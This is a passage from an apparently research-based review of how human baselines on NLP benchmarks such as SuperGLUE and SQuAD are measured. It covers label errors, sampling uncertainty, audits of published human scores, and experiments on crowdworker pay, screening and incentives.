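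| Share of all items | Faultless reader matches key | System matches key | System's answer is really right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% with correct labels | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| 3% with predictable errors | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2% with random errors | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 95 | 96 | 95 |

If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a person who answers every item correctly can score only 95%. A system that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100% and ranks above that person, even though it answers one item in twenty incorrectly. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. It gives the example of two image classifiers that swapped ranks when scored on corrected labels.

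### Sampling error

Even with attentive workers and a perfect answer key, a score depends on which items the workers answered. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for this uncertainty. For a score *s* on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If researchers repeatedly drew new samples of items, about 95% of these intervals would contain the score that workers would get on an unlimited supply of similar items.

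The formula gives the six-point margin mentioned earlier for BoolQ's 89.0% on 100 items, and about two points for GLUE's 93.6% on RTE, with 500 items. If each of SuperGLUE's eight human task scores were as uncertain as BoolQ's, their average would have a margin of about two points, four times DeBERTa's half-point lead over people in early 2021.

The usual confidence interval formula slightly overstates certainty for small samples. In simulations with 100 items by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which extends lower than the simple interval for a score of 89 out of 100, covering 81.4% to 93.7%.

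A score has a larger standard error when the test asks several questions about each passage. One hard passage can lower the scores on all its questions, so the questions aren't independent. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error of a language model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it increased the standard error by only a tenth.

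None of these intervals accounts for which workers happened to be sampled. If workers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, the average of four workers has a standard error of 2.5 points from that source alone, however many items they answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that small samples can make baselines noisy and advises researchers to calculate in advance the sample size they need.

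A conservative estimate of human performance is expected to err low, but a particular sample can still err high, so the estimate is not a statistical lower bound. Suppose well-trained people would score 88% across all of a benchmark's items, and a crowd with brief training would score 86%. The crowd's baseline is conservative by two points on average. Yet on a random sample of 100 items, the crowd would score 89% or more about one time in four, which is above the well-trained people's 88%.

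### Estimating worker error without a key

When researchers have several workers' answers but no answer key they trust, they can estimate how often each worker is wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for doing this with medical records, where the patient's true answer may be unavailable. Researchers commonly start with the majority vote on each item and measure how often each worker agrees with it. They then recalculate the answers, giving more weight to the workers who seem more accurate, and repeat both steps until the results settle. The full model estimates each worker's error rates separately for each true label, so it can account for a worker who says "yes" too often.

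The weighted answer can differ from the majority answer. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), two of three annotators choose the first of two categories, but the model gives the second a probability of 89% because it is four times as common and the annotator who chose it is the most reliable. An annotator who guesses gets no weight. In the last row of the table of five workers, ignoring the three guessers would raise the score from 83.8% to about 95%.

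The method works only if workers are right more than half the time on average. Otherwise, as Gao and Zhou show, it cannot distinguish the true answers from the same answers reversed. They also describe a crowd in which half the workers know one type of item and half know another. If one type is much more common, the model gives most weight to the workers who know that type, and simple voting does better on the rare items.

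Shared errors are the more serious problem for human baselines. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that workers err independently given the true answer, so agreement among them raises its estimate of their accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of news texts in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Kohli found that Dawid-Skene, applied to nine language models' answers to MNLI, matched the answer key on 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a simple vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on another dataset.

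If the five workers lapse at random and all misread the convention on the same tenth of the items, the model would treat the misreading as correct and estimate each worker's accuracy at about 90.5%. Scored against the key, they would average 82.4%. Researchers could infer from such a gap that the crowd and the key disagree systematically, but they would have to read the items to find out which is right.

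## Audits of published baselines

The same human score can result from careless workers, a misread convention or a faulty answer key, so judging a baseline requires checking how researchers collected it. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues examined the baselines for SuperGLUE and both versions of SQuAD, a test whose answers are taken word for word from a passage. By then the human baseline ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's. Systems outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, which include two diagnostic sets excluded from the average. Declerck and colleagues argued that these comparisons limited people's scores and favored systems, so claims of superhuman performance were premature.

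### Ten human scores side by side

The SuperGLUE system scores are the best that Declerck and colleagues listed for each task. The SQuAD system scores are the best of 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*.

| Task | Human score | Best system | Pay per hour | Test items people answered | Human answer that counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 92.4 | $23.75 | 100 of 3,245 | Vote of five |
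| CommitmentBank (F1) | 95.8 | 98.6 | $23.75 | 100 of 250 | Vote of five |
| COPA | 100 | 99.4 | $23.75 | 100 of 500 | Vote of five |
| WSC | 100 | 98.6 | $23.75 | All 146 | Vote of five |
| RTE | 93.6 | 96.0 | $17 | 500 of 3,000 | Vote of five |
| ReCoRD (F1) | 91.7 | 96.4 | $3.60 | All 10,000 | One worker |
| MultiRC (F1) | 81.8 | 89.6 | Not stated | Part of the test set | Vote of four |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.7 | Not stated | 300 of 1,400 | Average of four individuals |
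| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 91.2 | 95.4 | $9 | All | One worker |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 89.5 | 93.0 | $10.50 | All | Vote of about five |

Some of these entries are less exact than they look. The $17 for RTE is the average across all the GLUE tasks, for which Nangia and Bowman set different rates. The $23.75 is also an average. Wang and colleagues took it from TurkerView, a website that tracks what requesters on Mechanical Turk pay. For MultiRC, Declerck and colleagues wrote that people had labeled all 166 test questions, but Wang and colleagues noted that the human score came from an earlier release containing only part of their test set.

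Declerck and colleagues called the use of different sets of items for people and systems on most of SuperGLUE the "most glaring problem". The complaint is fair, but it does not show that the human scores are too low, because a random sample of 100 items is as likely to be unusually easy as unusually hard. On BoolQ, the best system led by 3.4 points, well within the six-point margin of error calculated earlier for the human score. The small sample is therefore a reason to doubt that the system was really ahead, but not a reason to expect that people would have scored higher on all 3,245 items.

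The choice of scoring rule affects human scores systematically. WiC's human score is the average of four individuals' scores. Scoring their combined vote instead would probably have raised it, but people outscored the systems on that task anyway.

### SQuAD 1.1 and the wording of answers

For SQuAD 1.1, the scoring rule probably lowered the human score by several points. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers. At least two more workers then highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each question. To get a human score, the researchers graded one worker's answer against the others.

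Two careful workers can easily highlight different words. One of the dataset's questions asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and its answer is "within a cloud". A worker who highlights only "cloud" has understood the passage equally well. If both other workers included "within", that answer scores 0 under exact match, which requires the same words apart from articles and punctuation. It scores 0.67 under F1, which measures word overlap on this task.

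Suppose every question has two equally good answers and no worker misreads a question. Each worker independently chooses the more popular wording 70% of the time. A worker who uses the popular wording matches at least one of two colleagues 91% of the time, and a worker who uses the other wording does so 51% of the time. The average exact-match score for workers is therefore 79%. A system that always gives the popular wording would score 91% against the same two colleagues, but systems can match any of the three workers' answers, which raises its score to 97%. The 18-point gap between people and the system comes entirely from the scoring.

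The real figures fit this account. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) lists a human exact match of 82.3 and an F1 of 91.2, which means many of the human "errors" must have overlapped with an accepted answer. Declerck and colleagues found the best system 8.3 points ahead of people in exact match. In F1, which penalizes small differences in wording less, the best system of 2020 was only 4.2 points ahead.

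*FQuAD* (2020), a French version of the test, treated each of three answers in turn as the human answer and averaged the scores. The result doesn't depend on which answer researchers pick, but people still lose points for wording. They scored 92.1 in F1 and 78.4 in exact match, an even wider gap than in English.

Comparing workers with one another can also hide mistakes, since a worker who misreads a question the same way as a colleague gets full credit. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions and found that 6.1% had no unique answer or had a crowd answer they disagreed with. One question asks for "the main goal" of criminal punishment, although the passage mentions only "a major goal". Differences in wording probably lower human scores more than these errors do, since people score much higher in F1 than in exact match, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

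The choice of method can change the human score by more than most of the gaps in the table. Rajpurkar and colleagues first published a human F1 of 86.8, for SQuAD 1.0. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing test based on news articles, cites a SQuAD human score of 90.5 from the dataset's makers but gives 80.7 by a different method. The best published system at the time scored 77.8, which is 12.7 points below 90.5 but only 2.9 below 80.7. Secondary accounts can obscure the procedure. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes people answering multiple-choice questions, where the wording of their answers would not affect the score, but SQuAD has no answer choices.

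### Disputed gold labels

Declerck and colleagues also read through the answer keys and published more than two dozen items that they considered wrong or ambiguous. Some are plainly wrong. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage calls shower gel "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the gold label is "true", so a worker who reads the passage properly is marked wrong.

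In MultiRC, the reader marks each of several candidate answers as true or false. One question asks what causes a moving object to change its motion. The key marks "Mass of the object" true and "The object's mass" false. Another asks how old the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt was when he died. According to the passage he was 81, but the key treats the candidates as follows:

- "At the age of 81" is true.
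- "81" is false.
- "80 years old" is true.
- "80" is false.

Anyone who gives the same verdict on both ways of writing an age will match exactly two of these four labels, whether or not they have read the passage. They will also get no credit for the question on MultiRC's second measure, which requires every candidate to be marked correctly.

Other complaints are weaker. In one CommitmentBank item, a speaker says, "I don't think they should abolish it," and the statement to judge is "they should abolish it". The gold label is "false" because CommitmentBank was built to record how far a speaker is committed to a claim, and this speaker clearly rejects it. Declerck and colleagues objected to labels like this, arguing that not believing something does not make it untrue, so the passage leaves the question open. They also wrote that such patterns confuse people, but Wang and colleagues' trained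 workers matched the key on 98.9% of the CommitmentBank items they answered. The figure is so high partly because the benchmark includes only items on which the original annotators largely agreed, but the workers evidently had no trouble with the labeling convention.

The examples show that some labels are wrong, but not how many. Declerck and colleagues chose them by hand, mostly from tasks where the human score looked suspiciously low, and reported no error rate. For BoolQ, the small checks described earlier give a better idea of how common wrong labels are.

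### The Copenhagen experiment

The word-sense test WiC takes its pairs of contexts from dictionaries and similar resources, on the assumption that such examples make the different senses easy to tell apart. Its human annotators therefore received no definitions. Declerck and colleagues tested this assumption at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022 by asking 25 participants to judge six WiC items.

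| Word | The two contexts | Gold label | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | A dead telephone line; "a dedicated line" | Same | 11 | 14 |
| love | A mother's love; the theater as a first love | Different | 9 | 16 |
| work | Dough that does not work easily; "work the phones" | Different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | "Fall asleep"; she fell to pieces | Same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | A depressing picture of life in Poland; no clear picture of himself | Different | 18 | 7 |
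| take | Taking sugar in coffee; taking a reading | Different | 4 | 21 |

On three of the six items ("line", "fall" and "picture"), most participants chose the answer that the key marks as wrong. The vote on "line" was close to even, but the majorities on the other two were large. Carelessness is unlikely to explain a vote of 18 to 7, because random guessing would rarely produce so lopsided a result.

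The experiment is too small and selective to support conclusions about WiC as a whole. The participants' individual answers matched the key 52% of the time overall, about the rate expected from guessing, whereas the four people behind WiC's official baseline averaged 80% on their 300 items. Either the six items were far harder than usual, which is more plausible, or the conference participants were far worse at the task. Declerck and colleagues also include the three items on which the majority contradicted the key in their list of ambiguous or wrongly labeled WiC examples, but they do not explain how they picked the six items or whether they drew up the list before the vote.

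The paper also does not report the participants' first languages, which could matter because they were tested on fine distinctions in English at a conference in Denmark. Declerck and colleagues themselves recommend that benchmark makers document this kind of detail. The experiment does support their modest conclusion that dictionary examples do not always separate senses clearly enough for people to agree.

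### Low pay as an explanation

Declerck and colleagues suggested that low pay may have lowered some human scores. On ReCoRD, they wrote that pay of $3.60 an hour "could be one of the reasons" that systems were well ahead of people. On MultiRC, where the pay rate is unknown, they suggested that pay might explain what they called an 18.2% human error rate.

Scores in the table do not consistently rise with pay. BoolQ's workers earned more than six times as much as ReCoRD's but scored lower, 89.0 against 91.7. The tasks also differ in difficulty, answer-key quality and scoring method, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of pay. That would take an experiment that varies pay on a single task. Scores vary even when pay is the same. Wang and colleagues paid an average of $23.75 on all the tasks they measured, and their human scores range from 89.0 on BoolQ to 100 on COPA. They also tested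 workers, apparently at the same rate, on several tasks they later left out of SuperGLUE. On one of these, PAWS, which asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning, the workers scored 84% and BERT scored 91.9%. Wang and colleagues described their human baselines on such tasks as "admittedly conservative", but the workers scored low despite high pay.

ReCoRD is a particularly poor example because of how its test questions were chosen. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) generated questions automatically from news articles by replacing a name with a blank. Workers then answered all the candidate questions and got about half right. For the test set, the researchers kept only questions that two workers had both answered correctly, then gave each one to another worker, whose answers produced the human score. The workers who earned $3.60 an hour therefore look accurate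 partly because the questions that earlier workers missed had been removed. Many of those questions were probably unanswerable, so the filter had a good purpose, but it raises the human score, while low pay may lower it. The size of either effect cannot be determined from the human score of 91.7.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at samples of the questions the last worker missed, about 8% of the total. In most cases the worker had narrowed the choice down but could not settle on one name. Often two names fitted equally well unless the reader had some background knowledge. These errors seem to come more from ambiguity than from lack of effort, and better pay would not have supplied the missing knowledge.

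### What MultiRC's 81.8 measures

Declerck and colleagues misread the human score on MultiRC. They got an error rate of 18.2% by subtracting the human F1 of 81.8 from 100, but F1 is not the share of answers that people got right. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 61.1 for a baseline that gives every candidate the same label, which is possible only if the label is "true" and about 44% of the candidates are true. That baseline is wrong on about 56% of the candidates, but subtracting its F1 from 100 would suggest 39%.

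With the same mix of labels, a human F1 of 81.8 could mean an error rate from about 14%, if people only missed true answers, to about 20%, if they only accepted false ones. The figure of 18.2% happens to fall inside this range, so the mistake may not have changed the number much. The other human score on MultiRC, which is more informative, shows that people marked every candidate correctly on only 51.9% of the questions.

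That percentage is much higher than scattered mistakes would produce. Each question averages about 11 candidates, so if people made independent errors on 14% to 20% of candidates, they would get every candidate right on roughly one question in five at best. Their errors must have been concentrated on certain questions. Since the score comes from a vote of four people, which should cancel most individual slips, the likelier causes are difficult questions, ambiguous ones and contradictory answer keys like the one for Gurlitt's age. This calculation holds only if the items people answered resemble the full test set, and it can't separate those three causes. Still, it gives little support to the idea that underpaid workers were clicking carelessly.

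Declerck and colleagues wrote that they had found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but that without measurements under fair conditions "we cannot even claim the opposite". Some of the problems their audit identifies in the published comparisons, such as SQuAD's scoring rule and the wrong labels, imply that people could do better than their scores. Others, such as the small samples, do not show whether the scores are too low or too high. The audit also includes little discussion of procedures that favor people, including ReCoRD's filtering and SuperGLUE's selection of workers who did better in training.

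### How papers report their annotators

An audit like this depends on what benchmark makers publish. Two surveys from 2026 indicate how much natural language processing researchers usually disclose about the people who label text for them. Both cover papers from conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (the field's main professional body) and from related venues.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of each task. On 72 tasks that researchers had coded by hand, the model's output matched the final human coding 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders agreed with each other.

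In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge long machine-written texts, such as summaries and stories. They checked each paper for 20 details and gave credit for even incomplete information. Half of the papers reported seven details or fewer, and none reported all 20.

| Detail | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, share of tasks | Mei and colleagues, share of papers |
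|---|---|---|
| Number of items labeled | 86.0% | 85% |
| Recruitment | 90.4% (any account of it) | 35% (the platform) |
| Instructions | 34.1% (guidelines released) | 52% (any description) |
| Training or quality control | 18.7% (training) | 22% (any procedure to ensure quality, including training) |

The surveys differ most on recruitment, largely because they counted different details. Reporting that annotators were students or crowd workers is easier than naming the platform and the entry requirements. The two surveys agree closely on training. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that only 24.0% of tasks came with information about the annotators' language proficiency, which is surprising for research on language. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 29% of papers mentioned pay and about 30% explained how they handled disagreements between annotators. None used a power analysis to calculate in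 advance how many items the study needed.

Neither survey measures the reporting of human baselines specifically. Kunilovskaya and colleagues included them as a category but found too few to analyze separately, and Mei and colleagues studied ratings of generated text. The figures may also make reporting look more complete than it is, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation, and such papers probably describe it more fully than most. But researchers who do not mention training may still have provided it.

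Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021 but more slowly after 2022, when the association's conferences introduced a checklist of questions about authors' data and annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no sign that the checklist produced a large improvement. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave consistently fewer details than papers that used people to build datasets.

These gaps limit what a reader can check about a human score. Without the instructions, a reader can't tell whether workers knew the label convention. The "abolish it" item, for example, looks like an error until one learns what CommitmentBank's labels are supposed to record. If a paper doesn't explain how the answers were combined, a reader can't tell whether 90% describes a typical person or a vote among five, and can't convert one into the other without the individual answers. Those answers would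 also show whether workers missed the same items, which is the main clue for distinguishing a shared misreading from scattered inattention.

Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's answers along with the pay, training and guidelines. The SuperGLUE paper discloses much of this, including the full instructions for its own tasks, which gives critics more to examine than most benchmarks do. The MultiRC paper does not state what annotators were paid, so no one can test the suggestion that low pay explains the benchmark's human score.

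## Experiments on pay and effort

Several research teams have randomly varied people's pay for the same task, though not on the benchmarks discussed so far. In some experiments the better-paid group scored several points higher, while in others extra pay had no effect or led people to do more work of the same quality.

### A proofreading experiment

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words. The researchers had planted 20 common spelling errors in each article. For each error they found, workers reported the line number, the misspelled word and the correct spelling. The task offered 50 cents, and workers learned of any further terms only after accepting it.

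The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three bonus rules: no bonus, an extra dollar for everyone, or an extra dollar for those who found 75% of the typos that other workers found. They also varied the risk of rejection. On Mechanical Turk, the requester who posts a task can reject finished work, in which case the worker loses the payment and their approval rating falls. Half of the groups faced this ordinary risk. The researchers promised the other half payment if they found just one typo, and the first typo always came before line 3.

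The table shows the average number of typos found, relative to workers with no bonus and no promise.

| Bonus | Ordinary risk of rejection | Payment promised for one typo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (comparison group) | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | About 0 |
| $1 for finding 75% of the typos others found | +1.3 | No significant difference from +1.3 |

A gain of 1.3 typos is 6.5% of the 20 in each article. The conditional bonus worked as well as the unconditional one and cost less, because workers under the ordinary risk earned an average of 97 cents instead of $1.50. This average implies slightly under half of them reached the 75% target. Without a bonus, promising payment for minimal work lowered quality by about as much as an extra dollar raised it.

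### Why unconditional pay might improve work

It is not obvious why people would work harder for a dollar they will get anyway. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers treat even a flat payment as conditional because they fear rejection. In their model, a worker chooses the quality of work, *q*, that maximizes

*p* × P(base | *q*) + *b* × P(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*).

Here *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus, and *c*(*q*) is what the effort costs the worker. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment for work of quality *q*.

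Suppose a worker thinks requesters accept careless work 80% of the time and careful work 95% of the time. Being careful then adds 7.5 cents to the expected payment when the task pays 50 cents, and 22.5 cents when it pays $1.50. A worker who needs 15 cents to justify the extra effort will be careful only at the higher rate. If payment is certain, being careful adds nothing to the expected payment at either rate.

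One comparison in the experiment doesn't fit this explanation. Among workers who were promised payment, those who also got the unconditional dollar found about 1.5 more typos than those who didn't, although the model predicts no difference. Ho and colleagues did not include this comparison among the six they tested. The workers may have doubted the promise or responded to generous pay with better work. A second experiment, in which workers judged whether pairs of images were identical, makes pleasant surprise a less likely reason. Workers who unexpectedly received an extra dollar did no better than workers who knew from the start that the task paid $1.50, but both groups outperformed workers who got 50 cents.

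### The size and conditions of the bonus

In the proofreading follow-ups, a 5-cent bonus for reaching the 75% target did not improve the work, but larger bonuses did, with diminishing returns. Across the range, workers found 1.4 more typos for each additional dollar.

Workers offered a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the typos that others found caught 1.2 more typos than workers offered no bonus. Offering the same bonus for a 25% target produced a similar gain of 1.1 typos, though the evidence was weaker. Requiring workers to find as many typos as everyone else had no clear effect, possibly because some gave up.

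The wording of the target also affected how many typos workers found. Those who needed to find "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those who needed to find 25%, although both targets equalled five of the 20 typos. They also found about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus. They did not stop reading earlier than the 25% group, so they probably read less carefully. Workers did not know how many typos there were, and those with the percentage target may have assumed they needed more than five.

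### Effort-responsive tasks

A task is effort-responsive if trying harder produces better answers. Ho and colleagues took the idea from Camerer and Hogarth's 1999 review of economics experiments and tested it on four tasks, using the time workers spent as a rough measure of effort.

| Task | Extra time and quality among workers with no bonus | Effect of a $1 performance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 0.42 more typos found per minute | Better |
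| Comparing 20 pairs of images | 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Better |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant relationship | No significant difference overall |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No significant relationship | No significant difference |

Bonuses seem to have failed on the last two tasks for different reasons. Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, which left little room for improvement. On the hardest image, the bonus group scored 93.5% and the others 92.3%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. On the speech task, workers without a bonus averaged only 75.4%, which left much more room, but none of the three bonus targets raised the average, perhaps because listeners who cannot make out an accent gain nothing by trying harder.

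Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and time is an imperfect measure of effort. More skilled workers may also be more patient, for example, in which case the extra minutes did not cause all of the improvement. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not causal, but recommend it as an inexpensive check. Before deciding whether to offer a bonus, a requester can run a small pilot at fixed pay and see whether workers who take longer do better.

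### Studies that found little effect

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported that higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. The Penn Gazette, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, describes one of their experiments, in which people put jumbled traffic-camera images back in order. According to Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Mason and Watts paid a fixed amount per completed task, regardless of quality, and let workers continue for as long as they liked, though the magazine describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy. When pay per task is fixed in this way, a worker can earn more by doing the next task than by improving the current one.

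Mason and Watts also asked workers afterwards what they thought the work was worth. Better-paid workers named higher amounts, and at every pay level the average answer was more than the workers had received. The payment may therefore have served as an anchor, a first number that shapes later judgments, so that better-paid workers felt no better paid than the others.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the additional instructions Mason and Watts gave workers may have made clear how good the work had to be. If workers already know what requesters will accept, higher pay gives them no reason to exceed it. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Ho and colleagues did not repeat the image-sorting task with and without the additional instructions. The image-sorting task may also resemble the accented speech, with some pairs of images too similar for effort to help.

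In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 ways of motivating workers and found little difference in quality. Four of the schemes tied pay to performance, but only 3 cents was at stake on top of a 30-cent payment. The 5-cent bonus in the proofreading task also failed, which suggests that such sums are too small to make a difference.

Yin and colleagues found no difference between bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents, either for clicking a button quickly or for finding five differences between two pictures. The base payment was 1 cent, so even the smallest bonus was four times as large. The result shows that bonus size had little effect within that range. It does not show that bonuses were useless, because there was no group without one.

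Changing the bonus between two tasks did affect performance. When the bonus for the second pair of pictures fell from 32 cents to 4, the number of differences workers found, out of five, fell by 0.76 relative to workers whose bonus stayed at 32 cents. Raising the bonus from 4 cents to 32 increased the number found by 0.30 relative to a constant 4 cents. Pay may therefore affect effort partly through what workers have come to expect, so comparing hourly rates from different years or platforms is risky.

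### Paying students to try harder on tests

*An Experimental Study of the Effects of Monetary Incentives on Performance* (Braun, Kirsch and Yamamoto, 2011) reports the closest of these experiments to a reading benchmark. About 2,600 American high school seniors at 59 schools answered reading questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national testing program that has no effect on students' grades. Some students received no money, some got $20 in advance, and others got $5 in advance and another $15 for each of two randomly chosen questions they answered correctly.

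The unpaid students averaged 289.2 points. According to a summary by the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, students paid a fixed amount scored 3.4 points higher, and those paid for correct answers scored 5.5 points higher. Viadero (2010), in *Study Finds NAEP Scores Rise When Students Are Paid*, instead reported gains of at least 5 points in both groups. In both accounts, paying for correct answers worked better. Viadero equated the gain to a quarter of the difference between eighth and twelfth graders' scores, or roughly one year of school. Braun and his coauthors concluded that NAEP may underestimate seniors' reading ability, much as Nangia and Bowman argued that GLUE's baseline underestimates people.

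A mathematics experiment isolates effort more clearly. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2017), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave some students an envelope with $25 just before a 25-question test and took back $1 for every question they missed. Because the money came as a surprise, it could not have affected how much they studied. American students given the money answered about 1.4 to 1.6 more questions correctly, a gain of roughly 6 percentage points. They attempted more questions, especially near the end, and were more likely to get the ones they attempted right.

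The same offer made no difference in Shanghai. The largest gain among the Shanghai schools came at the highest-performing one, so the test was not too easy to show improvement. Gneezy and colleagues think the Shanghai students were already trying hard. Whether money improves a score therefore depends on the people as well as the task. Unlike students taking a test that doesn't count, crowd workers risk their pay and their approval rating, so a bonus might help them less than it helped the Americans.

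Paying students does not always improve their performance either. *Monetary Incentives for Low-Stakes Tests* reports that payment did not help on a test that had no consequences for them.

### Which language benchmarks might respond to pay

None of these experiments varied pay on the benchmarks in SuperGLUE or GLUE, so applying them to human baselines requires inference. Workers probably do better on long passages when they try harder, because they can go back to check a date or finish a paragraph. The NAEP result supports this, as does a 2011 study by Harris, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which workers judging the relevance of résumés were more accurate and spent more time when their pay depended on performance.

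Quick judgments of grammar, such as those in CoLA, probably improve less with extra pay or effort. Someone who has read "The problem perceives easily" carefully is unlikely to learn much by looking at it for another minute. Some effort is still needed, because a worker who clicks without reading the sentence is guessing, but once workers read it, their knowledge of English and their dialect probably matter more than their motivation. COPA and WSC resemble the handwriting task, since the voted human score is already 100%.

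Paying workers more also does not teach them a label convention that nobody has explained. On a task like QQP, diligent workers may apply the wrong rule more consistently.

Low pay is most likely to have lowered baselines that rely on one worker per item, since a vote among five workers already removes most occasional lapses. Of these, ReCoRD's baseline is the most likely to have been affected because its news passages are long, although many of its workers' errors came from ambiguous questions.

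### Approval ratings, qualification tests and attention checks

Researchers also screen for careful workers. An approval threshold admits only workers who have had at least a certain percentage of their past work accepted, and it is often combined with a minimum number of accepted tasks. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) tested both requirements by comparing 15 groups of about 15 workers each on two language tasks. In one task, workers marked every mention of two entities in a 244-word document. In the other, they rated how positive or negative short texts were.

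Workers with approval rates below 99% did consistently worse on both tasks. Fewer than a quarter of them reached an F1 of 80% in marking mentions, the standard Kummerfeld set. The number of accepted tasks predicted performance less reliably. More experienced workers with high approval rates did better at marking mentions, but on the rating task the least and most experienced groups both did better than those in between. ReCoRD's requirement of 95% approval and 50 tasks looks lenient by comparison, although nobody knows how many of its workers were near the minimum.

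Many workers who meet a strict threshold still do poorly. In a follow-up, Kummerfeld admitted only workers with at least 99% approval and 1,000 accepted tasks, and 32 of the 92 still fell short of the standard for marking mentions. An approval rate reflects what previous requesters accepted, perhaps on much easier work and without careful checking. Requesters can also reject good work. High thresholds burden workers too. Kummerfeld estimated that reaching 5,000 accepted tasks, a common requirement, takes more than two months of mostly poorly paid work.

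Some workers also choose to drop out. In the mention-marking task, 657 people opened the task and returned it unfinished, while 216 completed it. Returns were more common in the groups that scored higher. A human baseline from such a task measures only the workers who stayed, who may be better at it than the average worker in the pool.

Kummerfeld concluded that higher pay alone would not produce better work, because the rating task paid considerably better than the other task and still got poor answers. This evidence is weak because both tasks aimed to pay $12 an hour, and the three workers who reported their earnings on the rating task made $22 to $51 an hour by finishing quickly. They may have been fast partly because they were careless, and the two tasks differed in much more than pay.

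A qualification test measures whether a worker can do the task. It can identify people who misunderstand the instructions, and with feedback it can teach the label convention, as SuperGLUE's practice round did. But a worker who concentrates during the test may stop once admitted. Workers who fail an unpaid test also get nothing for their time. One alternative, which Kummerfeld favors, is to open a short paid task to many people and invite those who do well to continue.

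Attention checks, usually items with an obvious answer placed among the real ones, are used to detect low effort during the main task. They catch people who ignore everything but often miss those who lapse occasionally. Suppose a worker guesses on a random tenth of true/false items and never misses a check when paying attention. That worker fails each check only 5% of the time, since half the guesses are right. Five checks would catch this worker 23% of the time, compared with 97% for someone who guesses on every item. Catching the occasional guesser 90% of the time would take about 45 checks. These figures assume that lapses are random, but a worker who skips long passages may still read every short check. Workers who paste the items into a language model can also pass.

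Researchers can also check whether workers noticed the conditions of the experiment. Yin and colleagues asked workers whether the bonus for the second task was higher than, lower than or the same as the bonus for the first, and excluded everyone who answered incorrectly. They kept 1,000 of the 1,214 people who did the clicking task and 1,000 of the 1,270 who compared pictures. Excluding these workers probably made the measured effect of changing the bonus larger, since people who don't notice a change in pay are unlikely to respond to it.

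Some researchers exclude workers who answer very quickly. But people may also guess quickly when they can't answer a question, as Gneezy and colleagues point out. Excluding fast workers therefore removes weak readers along with unmotivated ones, so the resulting higher average does not show how much the same people would have improved with more effort.

### Designing incentives

In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 crowdsourced studies of people making decisions with help from AI. Of these, 47 described both a base payment and a bonus. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they paid, though a few cited the minimum wage or a platform's recommendation. Kaur and colleagues propose a procedure in which researchers first decide which behavior they want to encourage and then document how the payment is supposed to encourage it. They also propose a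 reporting template and a public collection of payment schemes.

A human baseline needs participants to read every item carefully. Paying for correct answers to a few randomly chosen questions, as in the NAEP experiment, encourages this because participants don't know which questions will earn them money. The bonus has to be large enough to matter, and the chosen questions need reliable gold labels.

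## Experiments on instructions and training

Instructions, examples and practice can teach workers the rule behind an answer key, which higher pay cannot do. Several research teams have tested how much these matter, usually by giving similar people the same task with different guidance. Most measured how often people agreed or what they wrote, not how many answers they got right, so applying the results to human baselines takes some inference.

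### One set of posts, three sets of instructions

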